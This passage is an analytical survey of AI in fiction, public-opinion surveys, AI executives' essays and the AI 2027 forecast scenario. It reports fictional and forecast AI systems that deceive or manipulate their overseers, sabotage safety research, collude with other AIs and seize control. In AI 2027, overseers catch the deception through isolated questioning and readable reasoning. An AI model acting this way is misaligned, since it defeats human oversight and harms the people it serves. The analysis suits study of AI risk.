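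Sledge failed at alignment because his rule did not capture what he wanted. He also gave up control on purpose. The war had left him so distrustful of people that he made sure nobody, including himself, could alter the rule. This safeguard against misuse also prevented anyone from correcting his mistake.

In McCaffery (1991), *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, Williamson says he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people afraid of well-meant inventions. According to his notes, the theme was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He later recognised that the story also drew on his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where he had felt frustrated and overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them. Underhill is in a similar position, since the humanoids mean him no harm and he has nobody to fight.

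### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's robots follow a similar rule, but he draws a much more hopeful conclusion from it. His First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), four giant computers called the Machines obey this law and run the world economy of 2052. They have ended unemployment, famine and war.

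The plot starts from some small errors. A steel company has produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks for a check on the Machines and learns that no human can carry one out. Engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one, then repeated the process, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. (Asimov published this nine years before Good wrote about machines that design better machines.)

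Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful opponents, is ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin disagrees, arguing that the Machines would notice any disobedience and adjust their next instructions to allow for it, so their errors must be deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from single people to humanity as a whole, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer most from losing them. They are therefore arranging small failures that remove members of the Society from their positions. Nobody is harmed much; one factory owner, for example, loses his plant and takes a job with less responsibility at the competitor that replaced it.

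Other characters have a more modest view of the Machines. The official in charge of the northern region calls them only a tool and says that people must still find new data and think of the right questions. He gives the example of cotton buyers, who grade a bale by feeling a tuft but cannot explain how, so engineers have nothing to feed into a Machine. His view is close to the weak form of the claim about AI. Calvin's goes beyond the strong form, because she thinks the Machines now choose humanity's goals as well. She thinks they might lead people to bigger cities or back to farming, preferably without telling them.

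Byerley finds this horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful. She thinks people are losing nothing, since weather, war and economic forces always controlled their future. Her argument is only half convincing, because people could at least study economic forces and try to change them, as they did by building the Machines. Under the Machines, anyone with enough influence to change course loses that influence.

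Byerley also has no way to test Calvin's theory. Machines that were slowly breaking down would produce small errors too. When he asks one of them about the surplus steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin reads this as kindness, because knowing the truth would hurt people's pride. Her confidence is based entirely on the First Law and her lifetime of work with simpler robots, and the engineers can no longer inspect the Machines to check her theory.

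### *Colossus* and the price of peace

In the American film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a novel by D. F. Jones, the US government gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles so that human panic or error cannot start a war. The computer, Colossus, is sealed inside a mountain and has no First Law to stop it from harming people. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the connection between the machines, the machines launch missiles, and the governments have to restore it. The machines then combine into a single system that rules both countries. Good had joked about almost the same merger in 1962, but his version did not involve missiles.

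Colossus first solves a coordination problem. Neither superpower could safely disarm while the other kept its weapons, and after Colossus merges with its Soviet counterpart, neither can use them. In its final broadcast, Colossus promises that under its absolute authority it will also solve "problems insoluble to you", including famine, overpopulation and disease. It tells people that they will lose only their pride and will one day love it, but its designer, Charles Forbin, answers that they never will.

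Calvin also thought people might lose their pride, but the two situations are hardly alike. The Machines secretly demote their opponents. Colossus has scientists executed, watches Forbin day and night, and sets off missiles in their silos to punish an attempt to disarm them. Its builders told it to prevent war, and it has done so, so it is a failure of alignment much like Sledge's.

The film ends before anyone learns whether Colossus can cure a disease or feed a country, so the audience, like Forbin, has to judge the machine's offer by its record and its promises. Colossus also argues that being ruled by a machine is better than being ruled by other people. Alexander accepts something like this in his case for the Gardener, but only if the Gardener looks after human values. The people in the film cannot make Colossus meet that condition.

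### Machines that nobody has to control

Machines' control over people drives the plot of *Colossus* and "With Folded Hands" and explains the mystery in "The Evitable Conflict". In Asimov's "The Last Question", Richard Brautigan's poem and Iain M. Banks's novels, the machines are on humanity's side from the start.

In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), two drunk engineers make a five-dollar bet and ask the computer Multivac how to reverse entropy, the running down of the universe. It replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over billions of years, people ask Multivac's increasingly powerful successors the same question and get the same reply. Asimov called the story his favourite, according to Boing Boing's *Asimov's favorite story*.

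By the time of the bet, Multivac has already supplied the Earth with limitless solar energy. A later computer ends old age and death, and the population then grows so fast that people start running out of room, much as Good would predict a few years afterwards. People keep choosing the questions, and the machine never disobeys them. It is held back by a lack of data, which is close to one of Amodei's limiting factors. In the end, the last human minds merge with the computer. It finds the answer when nobody is left to hear it, and shows it by making a new universe. Asimov leaves open whether people have lost everything by then or have become part of something larger.

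Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967) gave Amodei's essay its title. In three short stanzas, the speaker imagines computers living peacefully among deer and pine trees while people, freed from labour, return to nature. The poem has no plot or account of how this came about. The people in it don't seem to decide anything, though the machines might.

Readers disagree about whether Brautigan meant the poem sincerely. Some of the evidence that he did comes from his life at the time. He was poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology in 1967, and he belonged to the San Francisco counterculture, where many people hoped that automation would do away with jobs and money. His friends there printed the poem and gave it away in the street. On this reading, the machines simply let people live as they did before they had to work.

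The case for irony rests mostly on the wording. Each stanza opens with "I like to think" and then breaks into an eager aside, the last being "it has to be!", which can sound like someone trying to persuade himself. "Watched over" could describe a guardian angel or a prison guard. Most large computers of the time belonged to governments, armies and big companies. The film-maker Adam Curtis used the title for a 2011 BBC series that criticised the belief that computers could create a natural, self-regulating order. Both readings fit the text, which may well be why the poem has lasted. Even a reader who shares its hope can find the last line a little sinister.

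Banks gave practical details that Brautigan left out. From 1987 to 2012 he published novels about the Culture, an interstellar society in which people live with very advanced AIs called Minds, and he explained how it works in an essay, "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994). The Culture has no poverty or money. People are free of disease, usually live for 350 to 400 years, and can change their bodies, including their sex. Machines too simple to be conscious do the unpleasant work, so that neither people nor Minds have to. Banks thought that a sufficiently intelligent planned economy could outperform a market, which Amodei doubts.

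People and machines in the Culture can all vote on important matters, but the Minds run the ships and habitats and understand far more than anyone else. The plot of *The Player of Games* (1988), which Amodei also draws on, depends on this imbalance. The Culture's machines manipulate a bored champion of board games into competing in a cruel foreign empire, and he learns only afterwards that they were using him to bring it down. He comes to little lasting harm and the empire deserved to fall, but he never agreed to the real plan.

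Banks saw that the main loss might be a sense of purpose. In the essay, he wrote that people "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless". He proposed adjusting how much supervision automated work needs, so that anyone who wants to take part can. The Culture also sends volunteers to help less fortunate civilisations, partly so that its citizens can feel they deserve their comfort. But if the Minds could do that work better too, the volunteers may be useful only because the Minds leave it to them.

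In his Culture novels, Iain M. Banks explores life with aligned superintelligences called Minds, but he says much less about how people came to build Minds they could trust. The novels take place long after that happened, so they cannot support the belief that anyone will achieve aligned superintelligence.

### Why success makes a poor plot

Authors have given several reasons why stories about machines that simply succeed are rare. Williamson told McCaffery that tension between characters is what finally involves readers. Once a story is under way, its own logic takes over from forecasting, and a writer who wants the unexpected may even prefer the least probable event. Williamson thought serious social forecasts mixed poorly with the demands of fiction, and said H. G. Wells had discovered this while writing *The Sleeper Awakes*. Wells soon turned from science fiction to arguing directly for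 the future he wanted.

Vinge described a different problem in a 2012 lecture. He said a story is hard to write when its most important characters are superhumanly intelligent, because ordinary people can no longer understand much of what happens. Asimov avoided this in "The Evitable Conflict" by keeping the Machines offstage and letting people guess at their motives. Even so, the critic at Asimov Reviews calls the story weak because it has no action or movement.

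The other writers avoided the difficulty in different ways. Banks sets most of his plots at the edges of the Culture, where it meets societies that still have wars and tyrants. In "The Last Question", Asimov chose a problem that takes longer than the life of the universe to solve. Brautigan did not need a plot because he wrote a poem.

Speculative fiction has lost faith in utopia through automation since Edward Bellamy, according to notes from Aberystwyth University. Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described an orderly, mechanised utopia at length and found a huge readership. William Morris disliked its machine-like society and replied with *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which machines do only the work that would be irksome by hand and people keep the work they enjoy.

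For these reasons, the number of stories in which AI goes wrong is poor evidence of how likely that is, and the Culture is equally poor evidence that things will go well. Heffernan (2023) goes further in *Orga is not Mecha*, arguing that literal readings of fiction do real damage. She traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction. That origin may explain why some people find the idea easy to believe, but an argument such as Good's should still be judged on its premises. The pull towards drama also affects writers who do intend to forecast. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, presents its forecast as a story with two endings.

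### What the public hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal, with Coughlan, later tested their eight categories on the British public. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people from a market research panel, weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI read one sentence for each hope and each fear, in random order and with no sign that the sentences came in pairs. They rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and then rated how likely it was to come true. In the reported percentages, "excited" and "likely" mean scores of 8 to 10, and "concerned" means scores of 1 to 3.

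| Hope or fear | Excited | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. These two hopes are also the closest to the promise of solved problems, since they concern drudgery and disease. The low figure for the likelihood of immortality is partly due to the wording, which described living forever, far more than Amodei forecasts. Gratification worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, even though the survey described AI as a perfect friend who is always there to listen. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw a darker side to the scenario despite the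 cheerful wording. That is plausible, though some people may just have disliked the idea of a machine as a friend. The results for obsolescence and alienation are harder to separate, because by an oversight both descriptions mentioned machines replacing human relationships.

About 62% of the survey's respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" There is little sign that fiction caused the anxiety, since only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI. The specific works they named were all films or television series.

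That survey came before chatbots were in wide use. Familiarity since then does not seem to have reassured people. The UK government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that as use and understanding of AI grew, a larger share of people expected it to harm society, and "scary" was still a common word for it. GovAI's review of many surveys, *What does the public think about AI*, is more cautious. It finds that the British and American publics may lean towards concern, but results vary between surveys and many people have mixed feelings.

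*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected hopes and fears from 330 people representative of the US population and sorted them into themes. The most common hope was for better social services such as medicine, with 74 mentions, followed by help with repetitive tasks, with 65. These are milder versions of the hopes for immortality and ease. Job loss was by far the most common fear, with 144 mentions, while 49 answers mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable. Some subjects appeared as both hopes and fears, much as Cave and Dihal's pairs would suggest. More jobs were mentioned as a hope in 22 answers, and some people expected AI to improve creative thinking and social ties while others expected it to weaken them.

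Work is also the main theme of the most recent British results, from a King's College London survey of the public, workers, young people and university students in May 2026. Its co-author Bobby Duffy told Euronews (2026) that respondents were watching AI develop with more fear than excitement, and four in ten said that AI has more disadvantages than advantages. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports that one person in five, and one student in three, expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. In 2025 Amodei had predicted that within five years AI could do away with half of the white-collar jobs open to beginners, and nearly six in ten members of the public agreed with him. The questions differ too much from those of 2019 to show how far opinion has moved.

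## What do the essays by AI company leaders promise, and how do they argue?

Since 2023, several people who build AI systems or invest in them have published essays about the future for the general public. Unlike Asimov or Banks, they present their visions as forecasts, and their companies stand to gain if readers believe them. The best-known essays are by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, and by Altman and Amodei, who run two of the leading ones.

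### What each essay promises, and by when

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. He imagines an endlessly patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist, artist and political leader, and he expects faster economic growth and new medicines to follow. He gives no dates. More than half of the essay is about risks. He rejects the common fears that AI will kill everyone, damage society, take all the jobs or worsen inequality. He accepts that it will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing laws and AI-based defences can handle that problem. He worries more that China will get ahead of the United States.

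In "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words from September 2024, Altman expects AI systems to work as personal assistants, teach people individually, help with health care and eventually perhaps make scientific discoveries on their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*. Each person could have "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence*. He expects most of this within the next couple of decades. He wrote that superintelligence could come sooner, in "a few thousand days", a prediction that made headlines, including that of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Three thousand days from the essay's publication would end in December 2032, and five thousand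 in June 2038, though Altman added that it might take longer.

Altman was more specific in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), which said the takeoff had already started. He expected AI systems that could work out new insights in 2026, robots that could do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He conceded that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought society would get rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

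Amodei has written the longest essays of this kind. *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared about three weeks after "The Intelligence Age", and in January 2026 he published a companion essay about risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

| Essay | Main promise | By when | Space for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | AI tutors and assistants, faster growth, new medicines | No dates | More than half, mostly rebuttal |
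| Altman, 2024 | A team of AI experts for everyone; better education and health care | A couple of decades | A general warning of two sentences and a reassuring paragraph on jobs |
| Amodei, 2024 | A century of biological progress, and less poverty | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Mostly set aside, except on peace and government |
| Altman, 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Short passages on jobs and alignment |
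| Amodei, 2026 | The same benefits as in 2024, in brief | Powerful AI perhaps within 1 to 2 years | Nearly the whole essay |

Amodei and Altman give similar dates, despite their differences in tone. In 2024 Amodei wrote that on an aggressive timeline his medical forecasts could come true in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. Altman's "few thousand days" covers much the same period, but it refers to the arrival of superintelligence rather than its results.

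In his first essay, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was 2026. In the second, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote in January 2026 that it could be as little as one to two years away, which meant 2027 or 2028. That would move the same medical results to between 2032 and 2038. A delay of a year or so is small for a forecast like this, and he says he has become more confident about the general direction.

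### Why Amodei wrote about benefits and risks separately

Near the start of the 2024 essay, Amodei explains why he and Anthropic usually say little about the benefits of AI. He has four reasons:

- He thinks market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, while people can still change how likely the risks are. Talking about risks therefore does more good.
- An AI company that talks about wonderful benefits can sound like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the harms.
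- He dislikes grandiosity, and especially leaders who talk as if they were prophets bringing salvation.
- Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the subject less seriously, and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people, and that they also needed a picture of a future they could work towards together, in which everyone is better off.

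Amodei says his first essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and his second is about whether humanity can get that far. The second essay's title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". He sorts the risks into five groups: AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. He also warns against "doomerism", which he describes as treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In a footnote he compares this to his earlier warning about prophets, because he thinks prophecies of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of salvation.

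Putting the benefits and the risks in separate essays lets Amodei describe a good outcome in detail without constantly noting what might prevent it. But readers of the first essay don't learn how likely that outcome is. He gives no probability in the second essay either, saying only that if people act decisively and carefully, the risks can be overcome and the odds are good.

Some of the risks also come from the benefits, which is harder to see when the two are in separate essays. His fifth group of risks is largely problems that success would cause. He writes that if biologists make a century of progress in a few years, they may learn to raise human intelligence, which might also make people less stable or hungrier for power. In 2026 he lists the longer lifespan, which he presented as a triumph in 2024, among several sudden changes that society would have to absorb.

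His forecasts broadened slightly between the two essays. In 2024 the compressed century was a claim about biology and medicine, which he extended to neuroscience. In 2026 he writes that people will likely get a "century of scientific and economic progress" in a decade, if they deal with the other risks first. Growth of 20% a year was originally a dream scenario for poor countries. He now recalls suggesting that sustained growth of 10% to 20% may be possible, and applies the figure to the economy in general. He gives no new argument for either extension, despite his earlier doubts about economics.

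Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered the essay before it was published, working from a 38-page advance copy, and called it a sequel. Fortune (2026) complained that headlines had "inevitably focused" on one prediction, about entry-level white-collar jobs, which Amodei had already made in 2025. Fortune gave more attention to his call for a progressive tax, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. He tells billionaires to support a well-designed tax, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

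In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi called Amodei's essay good in many respects and said it was aimed at readers who know the basics but have not thought much about the subject. He also saw major problems in it, including "asymmetric bothsidesism", which seems to mean criticising two camps but being harder on one. The criticism has some merit, since Amodei opens with a warning against doomerism and no matching one against complacency. But he soon calls it absurd to shrug off the danger, and says that many American policymakers do so.

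### Four moves in two essays

Some researchers study these essays as persuasion more than as forecasts. They use the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future that people hope to reach through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing countries. For example, the US government's "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted nuclear power both as a source of electricity and as a way to reach a good society, with the government leading the way.

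Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to companies. He compares "The Intelligence Age" with *Machines of Loving Grace* and finds the same four moves in both.

Barkett describes a pattern in which a writer distances himself from prophecy before making predictions of that kind. His main example is Amodei, who says he dislikes leaders who sound like prophets just before forecasting the end of most disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the forecasts more persuasive because it shows readers that Amodei can recognize hype, but he does not accuse Amodei of bad faith.

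Next, the writer presents the arrival of AI as inevitable. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then adds the Intelligence Age as if it were simply next in the series. He also writes that "we" worked out how to turn sand into computer chips and then into AI, which makes the choices of particular companies and investors look like something the whole species did.

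The writer also admits a risk and then turns it into a reason for optimism. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. This makes a reader who still worries about work seem short-sighted.

Finally, the essays make the writer's company seem indispensable while hardly mentioning it. Neither Altman nor Amodei discusses investors, revenue or competitors, and Barkett argues that they don't have to. Amodei, for example, describes cures that require very advanced AI, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that might build it.

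Barkett concludes that the moves come at least partly from the two companies' position. Both companies make a powerful technology under few rules, with a great deal of money at stake, and need the public to accept their authority. He thinks people in this position would feel pulled towards writing the same kind of essay, whatever their personalities.

### How well the reading fits

Barkett anticipates the objection that Amodei is just hedging, as any careful writer would. He answers that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives, or still matters by the end of the essay, and that Amodei's opening disclaimers do none of these.

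That criticism is fair to the opening of Amodei's essay, but some of his later concessions do limit what he forecasts. He doubts that AI will inherently favour democracy and peace, so he predicts little about either and writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also leaves out mind uploading because he thinks it would take more than ten years even with powerful AI.

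Barkett replies, in effect, that Amodei withdraws the concession with the phrase "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand permanently. Barkett reads this as a projection that AI will make democracy permanent. In the essay, however, that outcome depends on a coalition of democracies securing the supply of chips, gaining a military lead and persuading most other countries to join it. Amodei calls this very difficult. A passage near the end supports Barkett's case better. There Amodei says humanity was already heading towards democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which is much more optimistic than his own examples of countries that moved away from it.

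Barkett also gets the numbers wrong. He quotes Amodei as offering speed-ups from "at least 10x" to "maybe 1000x" and calls this enormous range a rhetorical device, but the essay's figure of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years is only 100 to 200 times the normal rate. The range is still wide, and Barkett is right that it doesn't come from a model. Amodei acknowledges using no rigorous method for his list of medical forecasts.

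The first move, disowning prophecy, is hard to find in Altman's essay. Barkett's example is the passage in which Altman says the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story" but that the upside is tremendous. Altman concedes a risk there but does not disown prophecy, so the passage belongs with the lamplighter example. Without it, the two essays share three moves, and only Amodei makes the first, which Barkett considers the most revealing.

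Barkett's claim about inevitability holds up better. In the second essay, Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". This is a clear example of Barkett's point, although Barkett does not discuss that essay. Barkett also says that slower or differently governed futures "simply do not appear" in the essays of 2024, but in 2026 Amodei does consider stopping or slowing down. He argues against it, saying that if one company stops, others will carry on, and if all the democracies stop, authoritarian countries will carry on. That is a claim about a coordination problem, so a reader can dispute it by proposing a solution. By September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei was himself calling for a slower pace.

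It is hard to imagine an essay by the head of an AI company that would count against Barkett's claim about the fourth move. Praising the company is promotion, and Barkett counts leaving it out as a subtler way of making it seem necessary. Amodei's second essay is much more open about business. He estimates that AI and chip companies might one day take in $3 trillion a year, says that safety filters cut into Anthropic's profit margins, and names AI companies as a possible threat to everyone else. He also describes Anthropic's good practices at length, which some readers will find more self-promoting than his silence about the company in 2024.

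Barkett also worries that the public now depends on the companies to explain their own technology, because few outsiders understand it. Journalists still do some of the explaining. In its report on Amodei's tax proposal, Fortune reminded readers that Anthropic was hugely unprofitable at the time and had told investors it expected to break even by the end of 2028.

Two essays are weak evidence for a theory about the position of AI companies. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance, and that he has no comparable company to check against. He agrees with the more cynical reading that both men were reassuring investors and regulators, but thinks it is incomplete because the essays also help create the role of trusted guide to the future that the two men then occupy. Hassabis would make a useful comparison because he talks openly about the race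 between AI companies, but he has done so in interviews and might write differently in an essay.

Barkett says he has no evidence about how readers respond, so he describes the essays as attempts to create a shared picture, without claiming that they have succeeded. The British survey of May 2026, which found more fear than excitement, suggests that much of the public does not share that picture. Investors and officials may share it, and their opinion may matter more to the companies.

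He also objects that the people in poor countries whom Altman and Amodei describe as beneficiaries had no part in deciding what the future should look like. He says he is not arguing that the two men are wrong. A forecast can serve its author's interests and still be true, so this kind of analysis does not show whether AI will cure cancer. It does give readers a reason to look for the premises, which are easy to find in Amodei's essay and much harder in Altman's.

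### Fourteen texts by AI executives

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines 14 texts that leading figures in AI published between 2017 and 2025. It looks for what Pérez-Urbina calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems. Someone who holds it tends to see social problems as technical, look for a single fix, assume that a technical fix beats any other kind, and have a nearly religious faith in the result. Each tendency encourages the next, and the faith makes it easier to see the next problem as technical too. As an example, Pérez-Urbina quotes Andreessen's belief that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology".

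Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence. For example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" gets two codes, one for a utopian future and one for technology as the driver of progress. He then calculated two scores for each text. The first is the amount of material that supports the doctrine minus the amount that opposes it. The second is the smaller amount as a percentage of the larger, which shows how much the writer argues against his own position.

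Suppose one text has 40 points for the doctrine and 10 against. It scores 30 on the first measure and 25% on the second, so it is mostly advocacy. A text with 40 points for and 36 against scores 4 and 90%, while a text with 4 points for and none against scores 4 and 0%. The second measure is needed to distinguish a long internal debate from a short text that barely mentions the subject.

Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of positions. Support for the doctrine generally increased after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but opinions also moved further apart, and some leaders changed their stance considerably. The dominant story among supporters combined a utopian future with a claim that progress is inevitable, which fits two of Barkett's moves. He also identified a milder optimism among writers who are aware of its limits. The scores depend on how Pérez-Urbina coded each sentence, and he says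 they are a guide to what deserves closer reading, not an objective measure of what anyone believes.

This variety makes it harder to believe that running an AI company leads someone to write in one particular way. It doesn't refute Barkett, though, because he limits his claim to companies in the position of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Pérez-Urbina also noticed that the writers often admit a risk mainly to propose more technology as the answer. Amodei's second essay, which came out too late for the sample, fits this pattern only in part. He hopes AI will help people foresee the side effects of rapid progress and redesign markets once it can do every job. But he also asks for laws that make AI companies disclose what they find, taxes, more philanthropy and limits on chip sales, none of which is a technical fix.

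Amodei's two essays cover only part of the debate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three kinds of account: optimistic ones by people who want AI to develop faster, catastrophic ones about the loss of humanity's future, and critical ones about harm that AI already does, often to disadvantaged people. The first two reach different conclusions, but both usually assume that extremely capable AI is coming. Amodei starts from the same assumption and wrote one essay about the hopes that follow from it and another about the dangers. He does mention present harms, including companies whose models sexualise children and reports of chatbots driving people to suicide, but mostly as early signs of what powerful AI might do later.

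## What must a detailed scenario assume to reach a good outcome?

Amodei does not set out in either of his essays who does what, and when, between today and the cures. Writers of detailed scenarios try to do this by giving dates, actors and causes, so a reader who doubts the ending can look for the step it depends on. An essayist can assume alignment in a sentence, and a novelist such as Banks can set the story long after somebody achieved it, but a scenario writer has to say who did it, how, and in which month.

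### How *AI 2027* reaches its better ending

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Alexander, who wrote the essay on Moloch, rewrote the text in a livelier style. The team drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. Each OpenBrain system helps build the next. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded it for seeming honest, but it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. An older system notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Agent-4 has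 been spending effort on sabotage, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

The two endings branch in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials decides what to do. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. AI then kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

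OpenBrain's staff then cut the copies of Agent-4 off from each other and ask isolated copies the same questions about their past research. The copies give contradictory lies, which is enough to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is less capable, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and its goals are still wrong, but people can read its plans. Researchers try many training methods and read the system's reasoning to see which goals took hold. By January 2028 they have found a method that works, and Safer-2 is aligned. Safer-2 checks Safer-3, whose reasoning people can't follow, and Safer-3 designs a superintelligence, Safer-4, by April.

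Readable reasoning would plausibly help people discover that a system has the wrong goals. They would still need to learn how to train the right ones, which the researchers in the scenario do in about three months. The later systems also depend on tests written mostly by AIs. The characters know this, and they know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late.

### Peace, power and cures

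The American president uses emergency powers to move other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. China, which has about 10%, wants both countries to slow down, but neither government trusts the other, and talks in December 2027 fail.

In July 2028 China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. DeepCent-2 cares nothing for China and will settle for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs draft a treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and plan a jointly designed AI that will enforce both the treaty and their private bargain. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing and, around 2030, helps bring down the Chinese government. Countries join a world government that America obviously controls.

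This version of peace requires alignment to succeed in America and fail in China. A loyal DeepCent-2 might still have negotiated a treaty, but it would not have betrayed its own government. The peace is also an odd example of AI solving a coordination problem, because China's leaders never learn what they have agreed to.

The committee that controls the American AIs has ten to twenty members, including the president. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028. The team thinks the members could plausibly give up their power later or keep it indefinitely.

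The scenario covers the solved problems in only a few sentences. By October 2028 new medicines arrive weekly, with AI officials helping the American drug regulator. In 2029 the world has fusion power and cures for many diseases. Poverty ends even in developing countries, thanks to a basic income and foreign aid, though wealth inequality grows sharply.

This is much faster than Amodei's forecast. The weekly medicines begin six months after Safer-4 arrives, but he expects even a fast clinical trial to take about a year. Earlier systems could have designed some of the drugs, but the team gives far more thought to factories than to patients. It at least makes a rough calculation for robots. America builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month.

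### What the team thinks of its own ending

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because they thought it most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely keep humans in control. They call both endings forecasts and recommend neither, although they think slowing down is the better choice. They think the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like it, and ask both companies to publish their own scenario, even if it is only ten pages long.

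In November 2025 the team added a note saying that it had considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though its median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo also wrote that events were moving "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The Irish Examiner reports an update that moved the forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is harsher than the original text, which leaves open what the committee does with its power.

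### *AI 2040*, the same team's recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which describes the future the team would prefer. It is explicitly "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate the most advanced AI jointly, so neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. They spend a decade solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

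Compared with the slowdown ending, researchers get about ten years to solve alignment, and human governments make the deal before superintelligence exists. Plan A therefore needs less technical luck and more political luck. A reader commenting on the team's announcement argues that it assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The same reader asks why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, since it has the legal means. (In *AI 2027* the president does something close to that.)

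The economic forecast is extreme even with the slowdown. In a footnote that the reader quotes, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, compared with 20% in Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries. The average person's wealth also rises 200-fold in the footnote, partly because of a "Citizen's Dividend". But if the population hardly grows, mean output per person rises about 200-fold whoever receives the money. The dividend affects whether a typical person gets a share, so governments have to keep paying it for the benefits to be widely felt.

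### Worlds with a good ending built in

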